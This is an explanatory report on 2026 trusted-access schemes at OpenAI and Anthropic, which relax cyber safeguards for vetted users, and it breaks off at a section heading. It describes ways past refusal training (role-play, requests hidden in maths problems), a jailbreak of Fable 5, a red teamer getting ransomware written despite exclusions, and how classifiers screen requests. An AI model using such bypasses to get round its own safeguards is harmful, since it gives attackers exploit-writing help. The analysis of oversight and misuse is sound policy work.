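# Relaxing AI Safeguards for Vetted Users in Return for Accountability

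## What users get and what they give in return

Trusted access is an arrangement in which an AI developer relaxes its models' safeguards for users it has approved and holds those users to conditions that other users do not face. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Trusted access is most developed in computer security, where OpenAI and Anthropic both run schemes, and most of its present form dates from 2026. It aims to let people who protect software use a model for work that would be equally useful to an intruder.

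OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, affects a web-development tool called React Server Components, and React's maintainers had announced it five months earlier. The standard GPT-5.5 model either returned a warning about cybersecurity risk or declined and offered a version scanner and some rules for searching logs instead. With an approved account, the same model wrote a deliberately vulnerable server, a working exploit and instructions for running them.

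A defender and an attacker can ask for the same exploit in identical words. The defender wants to run it against a server they have just patched, to confirm that it fails. The attacker wants to use it on servers that have not yet been patched. The requests differ in who owns the target and whether the owner has agreed, but neither fact is in the text. A user can claim to have permission, but a criminal can easily make the same claim. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even plainer example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the start of a repair or a break-in. The text settles the matter only when users reveal that they mean harm. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page bans any request with stated malicious intent, even from approved users.

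### Why one rule for everyone works badly

Developers sort requests mostly through refusals and classifiers. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), developers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere usually train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of declined requests, or on pairs of answers in which the harmless one is labelled as better. The resulting protection is rather shallow. The paper cites research in which most of the effect came from the first few word fragments of a reply, and users have got past it by giving the model a role to play or by hiding the request inside a maths problem.

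Classifiers are separate from the model and estimate how likely harm is from the prompt, the reply or the account's history. Some are small networks that read the model's internal activity and use little enough compute to run on everything. Others are language models themselves, which are slower and use more compute. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can end the conversation, steer the model towards declining, or pass the user to a weaker model. A stricter setting catches more misuse but also interrupts more innocent work.

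That last drawback matters more for some subjects than others. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb deprives hardly anyone with a legitimate need. Security work, however, is dual-use. Analysts have to take malware apart, and penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems, have to break in. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed malware analysis and exploit validation among the tasks that its ordinary classifiers might interrupt. Developers who cannot tell users apart face what *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls "an all-or-nothing choice." They can either release the capability and accept the misuse or withhold it and lose the benefit.

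*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), an outside analysis of AI models that find software flaws, describes drawbacks to both restricting a model and opening it to everyone. Restricting access reduces misuse, but few people then get the defensive benefit, and the company decides privately whom to favour. Opening the model to everyone helps defenders work faster but also makes attackers' experiments cheaper. The paper reaches these conclusions by reasoning and does not measure how large either drawback is.

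Timing also counts against strict rules. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have models as capable as its restricted Mythos model within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without protections against misuse. If that is right, a refusal delays attackers only until they can switch to another supplier, while defenders who stay with the cautious company lose their head start. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial reason to find the argument persuasive. But it also admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release such a model to the public, which supports keeping strict rules.

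### The exchange

Under trusted access, the developer judges a request partly by who is making it. Users get fewer refusals in return for proving who they are, accepting limits on what they may do and, usually, letting the developer keep a record of their activity.

Proof of identity comes first because the other conditions depend on it. Anthropic checks photo identification for individuals and registration details for organizations, and OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to gain access. Verifying a name lets the developer hold a known user to the terms and gives that user something to lose by breaking them, though it is poor evidence of good intent.

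Users also accept limits on what they can do with the access. OpenAI confines its scheme to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and forbids passing the access on to customers. Anthropic covers work on an organization's own code and infrastructure by default and asks for a separate application for work on a client's behalf. Some uses are prohibited at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. A user who accepts such terms has in effect stated that the work is authorized, which is information the prompt left out. The statement may still be false, but the developer knows who made it and can withdraw access if it finds out.

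A provider can detect misuse only if it can see how its models are used, which is why records matter in these schemes. Anthropic makes data retention, the keeping of prompts and outputs for later review, a condition of entry. However, organizations that already hold an exemption for certain models can join with zero data retention for internal work. OpenAI handles approval and retention separately, so approved users do not automatically get zero data retention. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) had already warned that the company's more permissive models might come with restrictions on uses it cannot see, especially where customers reach them through another firm's platform.

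Approved users get safeguards that are only partly relaxed. At OpenAI, an administrator or user must enable the relaxed behaviour after approval, and some blocks remain even at the highest level. Anthropic tells approved users to expect some refusals of permitted work while it adjusts its filters. The second half of the React example shows where the boundary lay in May. The user asked GPT-5.5 with trusted access to run the exploit it had just written against a live address, and it declined to use the exploit on any target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of users, built the attack procedure and tested it on a local server, where it broke in and read the machine's system details.

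The developer gives up some prevention in return for a better chance of detecting misuse. When a refusal holds, the model never produces the exploit. A record lets the developer discover the misuse and close the account, but only after the user has the exploit. The trade is good only if nearly all approved users are honest or if the prospect of exposure deters the rest.

### What the developer loosens

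"Fewer refusals" can mean quite different products. The simplest is an ordinary model with relaxed safeguards. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of the OpenAI scheme now called Daybreak, works mainly this way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the screening around the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't change the model's own training. Anthropic does something similar with what it has called "reduced blocking classifiers".

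Removing the screening does little for the most aggressive requests, because the model itself still declines them. OpenAI trains separate models for those requests and offers them through the higher tier, Daybreak Red. It compared the models on an internal set of requests for tasks such as bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a machine and linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specially trained version, completed 95.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. One published example was a request for a Mac program that gets round the system's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote it; the others understandably did not, since a thief would want the same program.

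OpenAI chose those test requests from the advanced end of the field, so the 2.0% doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence. Completing a request also doesn't mean doing it well. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be permissive, and that the model should not be expected to beat the ordinary one at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber was also trained for skill. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports.

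Another benefit is early access, where the developer picks a few organizations to use a model before, or instead of, a general release. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 to search their own software for flaws. In June it added roughly 150 organizations, most of them providers of critical infrastructure. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was selecting organizations by their importance, whereas OpenAI had said in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wanted to base access on objective identity checks.

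In practice, the categories overlap. Every tier of Anthropic's scheme now includes Mythos models, and Anthropic moves existing Glasswing members into its top tier. OpenAI's Blue users get relaxed safeguards on some general-purpose models. But on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they have the same safeguards as the public, and only Red users get fewer refusals. A user's access therefore depends on the model as well as the tier.

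### Where the idea came from

The reasoning behind these schemes predates them. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) criticized a debate that had focused on whether developers should publish their models or keep them secret. Shevlane argued that publishing technical knowledge cannot separate good uses from bad ones, because recipients either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for anything, and nobody can take the knowledge back. With an online service, the developer keeps the model and lets people use it remotely, sets rules about who may do what, watches for violations, and can cut off a user or withdraw a capability. A company worried about amateur medical diagnosis, for instance, could vet its users and turn away anyone who wanted the model for that, without removing medicine from the training data. Shevlane also suggested different tiers of access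 for different kinds of user.

There were commercial precedents by then. OpenAI required approval to use GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and sorted applications into those it considered generally safe (pulling keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (social media posts). This only partly resembles trusted access, because approval let customers use the model but did not lift refusals that other customers faced. Google came closer by restricting who could use a feature of its Cloud Vision service that recognizes celebrities' faces. Shevlane offered no evidence that such controls had reduced misuse, and described the whole approach as in its infancy. Shevlane also considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with commercial interests, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, though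 the institutions to do this did not yet exist.

A related 2023 proposal would have required companies that rent out computing power to run know-your-customer checks, the identity and risk checks that banks must make. The checks were for people training their own large models and would not have covered people using finished ones.

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues proposed checks on users seeking access to dual-use capabilities, in a paper on misuse severe enough to harm humanity at large. A developer would first decide which uses justify access, then ask each applicant for a statement of intended use, much as universities review risky research before it starts. The developer could also check the applicant's government identification and past queries, and consult lists of known terrorists. After approval, it would monitor the account as banks do, for signs such as a sudden jump in activity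 or a change of owner. The developer could check permission only when someone tried to use the sensitive capability, or it could give approved users a separate, secured connection to a fuller model.

That list includes nearly every element of the 2026 schemes, but evidence that these elements work for AI is missing. Shah and colleagues reasoned from banking and gene synthesis, called AI access controls "relatively nascent" and reported no trial. One of their own examples should temper confidence in the banking model. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their payments into smaller ones, and legislators had to make such splitting a crime.

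While Wybitul and others worked on technical means of access control, a more assertive policy argument, called differential access, emerged in 2025. Its advocates thought developers focused too much on keeping attackers out and too little on getting defenders in. Attackers can use openly available models or steal better ones, so a general restriction may deprive only defenders. The advocates proposed matching access to risk by promoting weaker capabilities widely, managing intermediate ones through vetting and tiers, and denying the most dangerous to all but a select few. In one version, classifiers would block exploit-writing for the public but allow it for authenticated security researchers, whose use would be logged more closely. OpenAI launched something similar about eight months later. The advocates acknowledged that they lacked detailed models of how attacks would unfold, which made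 it hard to say how strict any tier should be, and that they did not know whether attackers would respond by hacking the chosen defenders.

### Timeline

The names changed several times in 2026. OpenAI's scheme was first called Trusted Access for Cyber. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the launch of Daybreak to May, and OpenAI now uses that name for the access scheme too.

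| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot |
| Early April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, with about 50 partners (Anthropic) |
| April 14 | OpenAI adds tiers and a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| May | OpenAI launches Daybreak (SiliconANGLE) and previews GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organizations and plans to enlarge its existing Cyber Verification Program |
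| August 10 | OpenAI introduces Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| October 6 | Anthropic updates its account of the Cyber Verification Program, which now has Defense, Red Team and Specialized tiers in place of a single level |

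## How applicants are vetted, and who decides

An applicant for trusted access fills in a form and proves their identity, and the developer then reviews the request. How much they have to prove depends on the tier they want. Anthropic has three tiers in its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) and OpenAI has two in Daybreak.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
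|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organizations | None |
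| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking patches | Individuals, businesses and governments | None stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses | None stated |

### Three applicants at Anthropic

An independent bug hunter looks for flaws in other companies' software and reports them, often for a reward. Bug hunters apply to Anthropic as individuals, from a paid account. They need a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. They also describe their work and accept the terms. Anthropic reviews applications faster when it can check the evidence independently, for example in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

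If the application succeeds, the bug hunter gets Defense Access, which covers independent bounty research within the rules of each bounty programme. This is the highest tier open to individuals, however many flaws they have found. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is only for organizations.

*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) is a first-hand account of applying to the program in September, shortly before the three tiers were introduced. Van de Meer blogs in German about computer security and sometimes reports exposed devices to their owners. A classifier had cut off a coding session in which van de Meer had no offensive purpose, and a weaker model had taken over. The application required photo ID, a form about the intended use, and publicly checkable evidence of security work. Van de Meer supplied the blog and some public profiles as evidence.

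A small penetration-testing firm can apply for Red Team Access. It must provide its legal name, address and registration number, and it needs only one professional credential in its own name. This can be a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known software flaws), the authority to assign numbers in that catalogue, full membership of FIRST (an international association of security response teams), or a testing accreditation such as CREST.

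A firm with none of these must supply more paperwork:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months

Oddly, a bug hunter with dozens of CVE credits can't get Red Team Access under these rules, while a tiny company with one recent credit in its own name has the required credential. The company must also attest to other things, including background checks and control over its staff's devices, and Anthropic warns that having the listed documents doesn't guarantee approval. Still, the two applicants differ mostly in legal form. Anthropic may reasonably think a company is easier to hold responsible, but it doesn't give that reason in the rules.

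Approval for Red Team Access does not cover client work, which is most of what a testing firm does and needs a separate application. The firm would normally register this work as a managed service, in which its own staff run the model and clients receive only the finished work. The application names a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Even if Anthropic meets that target, the whole process could take three weeks.

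A bank applying for its internal red team, the staff who imitate attackers to find the bank's weaknesses, has to show that it runs a proper security programme. It can do this with the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report (both come from outside auditors), or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It also gives the team's name, leader and approximate size, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provides one sign of competence, such as certified staff, published research or a redacted internal test report. A bank that counts as critical infrastructure adds its listing in a sector registry. A bank can't apply on behalf of outside testers, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to submit its own application.

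Red Team Access is probably enough for most banks. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access, but interbank transfer systems are among Anthropic's examples of what that tier is for. A team that tests those systems would have to prove it is authorized and list the activities that Red Team Access still blocks. While Anthropic reviews an application for a higher tier, it gives the applicant access to any lower tier they already qualify for.

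### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI publishes less about what counts as evidence. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they are at least 18. In a company, any user can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organization, its security capabilities, the work it wants to support and the workspace it will use.

Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, though some may have access as an exception. Users approved for Red need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access.

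OpenAI weighs identity, risk and intended use. It also considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion is in some tension with OpenAI's stand in April against central decisions about who gets access, because it requires OpenAI to judge how useful each applicant is to everyone else. It would tend to favour large security vendors over, for example, a small charity that only wants to protect its own website.

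### What the evidence can establish

All these documents are evidence about an applicant's past, and some are stronger evidence than others. A physical ID with a live selfie makes it harder to apply with a stolen scan. A registration number shows that a company exists, and an email address on its domain connects the applicant to it. A certificate shows that someone passed an exam. A CVE credit is stronger because it is a public record that the applicant found a real flaw, which suggests that they have handled at least one discovery responsibly. A redacted test report may show real paid work, but the redactions remove the details a reviewer would use to confirm it.

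None of this shows what the applicant intends to do now. An attacker with a clean record would pass, and so would one who had bought a respectable small company. Proof of competence doesn't help, because a skilled tester could do more damage with an exploit-writing model than an amateur could, though the skilled tester also needs the model less. A review can't reveal that an employee will run into debt months later, or that a criminal is already blackmailing them. Honest employees can also lose control of their accounts.

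Anthropic partly relies on employers to cover these gaps. An organization that wants Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks on staff and has certain account-security controls. The bank's red team also confirms that someone authorizes its tests, but Anthropic doesn't ask for the authorization of each future test.

Early applicants found the process quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, published the account of a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and received CVP approval that afternoon. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), a professional red teamer, describes waiting a few days for approval in April and says the verification "wasn't exactly robust". Helton then got the model to write ransomware, which the approval had expressly excluded. Because the model did not enforce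 that exclusion, Anthropic was relying on its vetting more than it had planned to in this case.

These are single accounts from the first weeks of an older version of the scheme, and a fast review isn't necessarily careless, because a reviewer can check an ID and a few public links in an afternoon. But a two-day target leaves hardly any time to investigate an applicant beyond reading their documents.

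As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it approves or rejects, or how often those decisions are wrong. An approval rate alone wouldn't show how well the vetting works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them mean harm. A review that rejects 90% of the harmful applicants and 5% of the honest ones would approve about 94% of all applicants, admitting 10 harmful ones and turning away 495 honest ones. Approving 94% at random would admit about 94 harmful applicants.

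Outsiders would need other figures to judge whether reviewers choose applicants better than chance would. Developers could publish how many approved accounts they later closed for misuse, and how many rejected applicants succeeded on a second attempt with better evidence. They could also hire testers to apply with false documents and report how many were approved. These measures would still miss some mistakes, because some misuse goes undetected.

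### Grounds for refusal

In October, Anthropic listed reasons why an organization might not get access. The organization's main business may not be defensive, Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the applicant is, or the applicant may have asked for a tier whose requirements it doesn't meet. Anthropic also considers factors that have nothing to do with the applicant's honesty: the legal environment in which it operates, the risk that someone diverts the capability elsewhere, and the risk that access "could be compelled".

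Compelled access means a government could order a company to hand over its account or use the model for the state. A company with excellent security and no wish to attack anyone might still be unable to refuse. Better documents won't help much, because the problem lies with the company's government, so an applicant in such a country may be ineligible for reasons it can't change.

Anthropic also said it takes "a more cautious approach" to organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the risk that they pass on or repurpose the capability is higher. It doesn't ban them, and the current rules list what a government red team should submit: its name, leader and size, confirmation that its tests are authorized, and evidence of its skill. Anthropic seems to be worried about contractors who might use a tool for testing defences for espionage or surveillance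 instead. It didn't limit this approach to foreign customers, so on its face the approach applies to American defence contractors too.

By December, the help page no longer included this list. It is unclear whether reviewers still apply the same criteria, so it is hard for applicants to tell whether they have a chance.

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days and can keep using the general models. These models can review code and patch known flaws, but Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes their safeguards as conservative enough to block most cyber work. Anthropic's rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

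### The US government's part

In June 2026 the US government began to influence who could use the strongest models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The order set up a voluntary process in which developers submit models for up to 30 days of classified testing before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute.

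The following week, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class that passed high-risk security questions to a weaker model. It also offered Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

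Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all its customers instead of trying to separate users by nationality, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. The firm warned that a business could break a nationality rule through a foreign contractor or an internal tool that forwards requests automatically. Trusted-access vetting wouldn't have solved the problem, because you can't tell from the passport of the administrator who applies for a company what nationality everyone else there who will use the model has.

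On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. OpenAI did not name them. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's AI standards centre evaluated Sol before the wider launch, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The department lifted its controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

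#### For and against official review

The Brennan Center warned that attackers with such a model could freeze payment networks, shut down hospitals and take telephone and internet services offline. Most of the victims would have no say in a developer's choice of customers, which is a good reason for a public authority to have some say on their behalf. Governments also have intelligence about front companies and foreign agents that a private reviewer can't see, and they don't earn money from approving applicants. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that selective access lets the two developers restrict dangerous capabilities and sell them at the same time, just as both were considering a stock market listing.

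OpenAI complied with the June request but objected to making the arrangement permanent, arguing that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises" and others. It described its cooperation as a short-term step towards a wide release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future models. So OpenAI objected more to officials choosing its customers than to official testing.

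Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, disputed the facts behind the restrictions on Anthropic. He is now an executive at Corridor, an AI security company, so he has a business interest in the outcome. The restrictions followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

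He also organized an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the restrictions. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. In her view, any fix would also make the model less useful to defenders.

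If Stamos is right about the other models, the restrictions took a tool away from defenders and barely hindered attackers. But his point doesn't fully address the officials' worry. Anthropic had made Fable public on the understanding that its safeguards would block the riskiest work, and the jailbreak showed that unvetted users could get some of that work anyway. A proof of concept is harmless in the hands of someone who will fix the flaw, but nobody had checked whether Fable's users were such people, so the argument that the prompts were defensive is only partly convincing. The better criticism is that the government's remedy was far too broad, since it also cut off approved defenders using Mythos 5.

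Official review also has a large gap for open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's approval. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's August framework takes a hands-off approach to them. The framework is voluntary, so it was never likely to bind the Chinese developers of models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Attackers who fail a check in the United States can use those models instead, though these may be weaker.

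#### The "trusted partner" list

The June order refers to "trusted partners" who receive new models early, but doesn't define the term. Just Security, a law and policy forum, noted that the order only calls for developers to "collaborate" with the government to select them. The order also doesn't specify how long early access lasts, or on what terms others get the model afterwards. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described places on the list as among the most sought-after in corporate America and reported that outsiders knew little about the programme.

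More detailed rules may exist, but companies that want to qualify can't read them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that the administration finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The account calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained in June that officials were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." A bank hoping to become a trusted partner therefore has little guidance on how to qualify, unlike one preparing for Red Team Access, which has a list of documents to collect.

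The government has a more settled role in Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government", which is why it sets no target time. Existing members of Project Glasswing didn't have to repeat this review for the models available in October. Anthropic's rules don't specify which agency is involved or what it checks. They also don't specify who decides if the company and the government disagree, so an applicant can't tell whether it needs one approval or two.

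### Who is left out

Access was narrowest in the spring, when Anthropic was selecting organizations for Project Glasswing. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview, and called the developers a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they could decide which defenders got the best tools. Lobbying favours companies with money and contacts. A volunteer who maintains software has neither, even if many large companies depend on that software.

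Anthropic's October tiers address part of this complaint. Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Defense Access is open to regional hospitals, municipal utilities, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. OpenAI's Blue tier also accepts individuals. But individuals can't apply to the offensive tiers at all, and new firms without a recognized credential must wait until their registration is a year old. Certifications and outside audits also cost money, so a young company may struggle to prove its competence. Newcomers with no public record are even worse off, since they may need the tools to build a record.

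Anthropic also offers the results of a model's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting users prompt a model directly, because a malicious user can steer it. A product that returns only a suggested patch or a security alert carries less risk. In August, Anthropic let Enterprise plan customers run Mythos 5 scans of their own code, began building the model into other companies' security products and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects, along with models and on-site engineers for critical infrastructure.

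This is a sensible way to reach people who would never fill in an application, and some volunteers may prefer a list of fixes to a model they would have to learn to use. But maintainers can't test their own theories about where their software is weak, and they depend on Anthropic to decide what to scan for. Anthropic still has to check that the recipient maintains the project, because a list of unrepaired flaws in popular software would be valuable to an attacker.

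Some of the help also doesn't include access to the restricted models. Anthropic's $15 million programme for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments pays for work with its public models, and StateScoop reported that the programme is separate from Glasswing. A town's water department can get credits and weekly training through the programme, but it would have to apply to the CVP for anything the public models block.

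Foreign defenders have the least certain position. The June order showed that they could lose access overnight because of their nationality, whatever vetting they had passed. Before and after the order, Anthropic said it wanted to include organizations abroad. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were reportedly among those with access when the company enlarged Glasswing in early June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Both are large public bodies allied or friendly to the United States, so their success is little guide to whether a small security firm in Vietnam or Nigeria would get access. In October, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to make more organizations eligible for Specialized Access, including some outside the country. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized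 Access to test its own grid must therefore satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic.

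## How safeguards are loosened for some users and not others

Approval adds a permission to an account, and the permission takes effect only when somebody uses that account to send a request. The developer's systems then have to combine information about the user with information from the text of the request. OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its systems do this.

### The path of a request

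Suppose an analyst asks GPT-5.6 Sol for an exploit to test a patch. The system checks whether OpenAI has approved the analyst's company, whether an administrator has enabled relaxed safeguards for this analyst or project, and whether the company's tier covers the model. If any of these conditions isn't met, the analyst gets the same safeguards as the public.

Next, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that family of models, a fast classifier scans each conversation for anything about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Conversations it flags go to a slower model, called a safety reasoner, which determines what category of threat, if any, the answer belongs to. GPT-5.6 Sol also has classifiers that monitor its internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until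 another check either ends the answer or lets it continue.

The system then compares the category with what the tier allows. One of the card's examples is chained exploit development, in which a user combines several flaws into one attack. The system blocks this for users outside trusted access but can allow some of it for vetted users. OpenAI blocks the most dangerous categories for everyone, whatever their tier. Monitoring continues after approval.

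The model may still decline a request that gets through all this. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, approved users should expect both system-level blocks and model-level refusals. A system-level block stops the request, slows it down or sends it to another model, and software developers may see it as an error code. In a model-level refusal, the model replies but won't help. Changing the account's classifier rules affects only the system-level blocks.

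OpenAI's descriptions differ slightly on how far those rules change. In August OpenAI wrote that Daybreak Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the system-level screening of security requests. "Removes" is probably too strong, because the July system card describes a more permissive setting that keeps some blocks, and OpenAI's August troubleshooting guide warns of system-level messages even after approval.

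### Changing the rules or changing the model

A developer can loosen safeguards by changing the classifier's rules for an account or by training a more permissive model. Anthropic's published scheme uses the first method. Every tier of the CVP includes the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic adjusts their safeguards by tier. OpenAI does this too, but it also trains separate cyber models for Daybreak Red.

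Per-account rules make sense if approved users are less likely to mean harm. Consider a hypothetical classifier that flags 80% of harmful security requests and 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 7% of the flags are correct. If vetting cuts the harmful share to one in 10,000, fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, so blocking flagged requests mostly stops harmless work. The second case assumes that vetting works, which outsiders can't yet check. Strict rules may block even more harmless requests from real professionals, since much of their legitimate work resembles an attack.

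The developer can also reverse a rule change quickly, restoring the standard settings without changing the model if an account is misused. But the method is only as precise as its categories. The text of a request still doesn't show who owns the target, so a looser rule allows both authorized and unauthorized uses of the same code. The method also needs upkeep, because patterns of internal activity differ between models and OpenAI has to retrain and retune those classifiers for each one.

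Training a permissive model deals with the refusals that rules can't affect. Those refusals accounted for nearly all the resistance on OpenAI's test of advanced requests, where Blue barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

Training permissiveness into a separate model is less selective, because everyone with access to that model gets the same permissiveness, whatever their job. Each variant also needs its own safety assessment and eventually a replacement. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026 and plans to remove it from its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, on February 1, 2027. Customers who built tools around it have less than nine months from preview to removal. The newest general-purpose model is GPT-6.2, while the newest cyber model is GPT-6 Cyber, so specialists may have to choose between the latest model and the most permissive one.

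### One exploit at three levels of access

OpenAI's React example from May shows both kinds of obstacle. One of the user's requests was for a demonstration of a publicly known flaw, with documentation. The other was to test the result by running a harmless command on a live internet address.

| Access | Request for a demonstration | Request to try it on a live address |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard safeguards | A system warning, or a refusal with safer alternatives | No response published |
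| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | A deliberately vulnerable local server, a working exploit and instructions | A refusal, with an offer to check which systems might be exposed |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No response published | A procedure for attacking live targets, tested on the local server |

With standard safeguards, the user might get either a warning from the screening system, which suggested rephrasing the request or applying for trusted access, or a refusal from the model itself. With trusted access, neither appeared for the first request. This is slightly puzzling, because OpenAI described the benefit as fewer refusals caused by classifiers, which alone wouldn't explain why the model itself stopped refusing. OpenAI didn't explain the change, but perhaps the model receives information about the user's status, or perhaps its refusals vary from one attempt to the next.

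Trusted access with the ordinary model stops at the second request. GPT-5.5-Cyber's procedure would build a list of targets from the address, attempt the attack and save the results, but the only reported success was against the practice server. OpenAI's example therefore shows that the model will prepare an attack on a live target, but doesn't show it carrying one out.

The published exchange did not establish that the user owned the address or had permission to test it. GPT-5.5-Cyber received no more evidence of this than the ordinary model did. OpenAI was relying on its stronger checks of the customer, the limits on approved use and its monitoring to make up for the missing evidence. That is reasonable for an experienced testing firm, but if an employee mistypes an address or lies about permission, the model no longer prevents the test by refusing.

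OpenAI's comparison leaves out two of the six possible responses. It also covers only one case, which the company picked to explain its product, so it can't show how consistently any level behaves.

### Permission or skill

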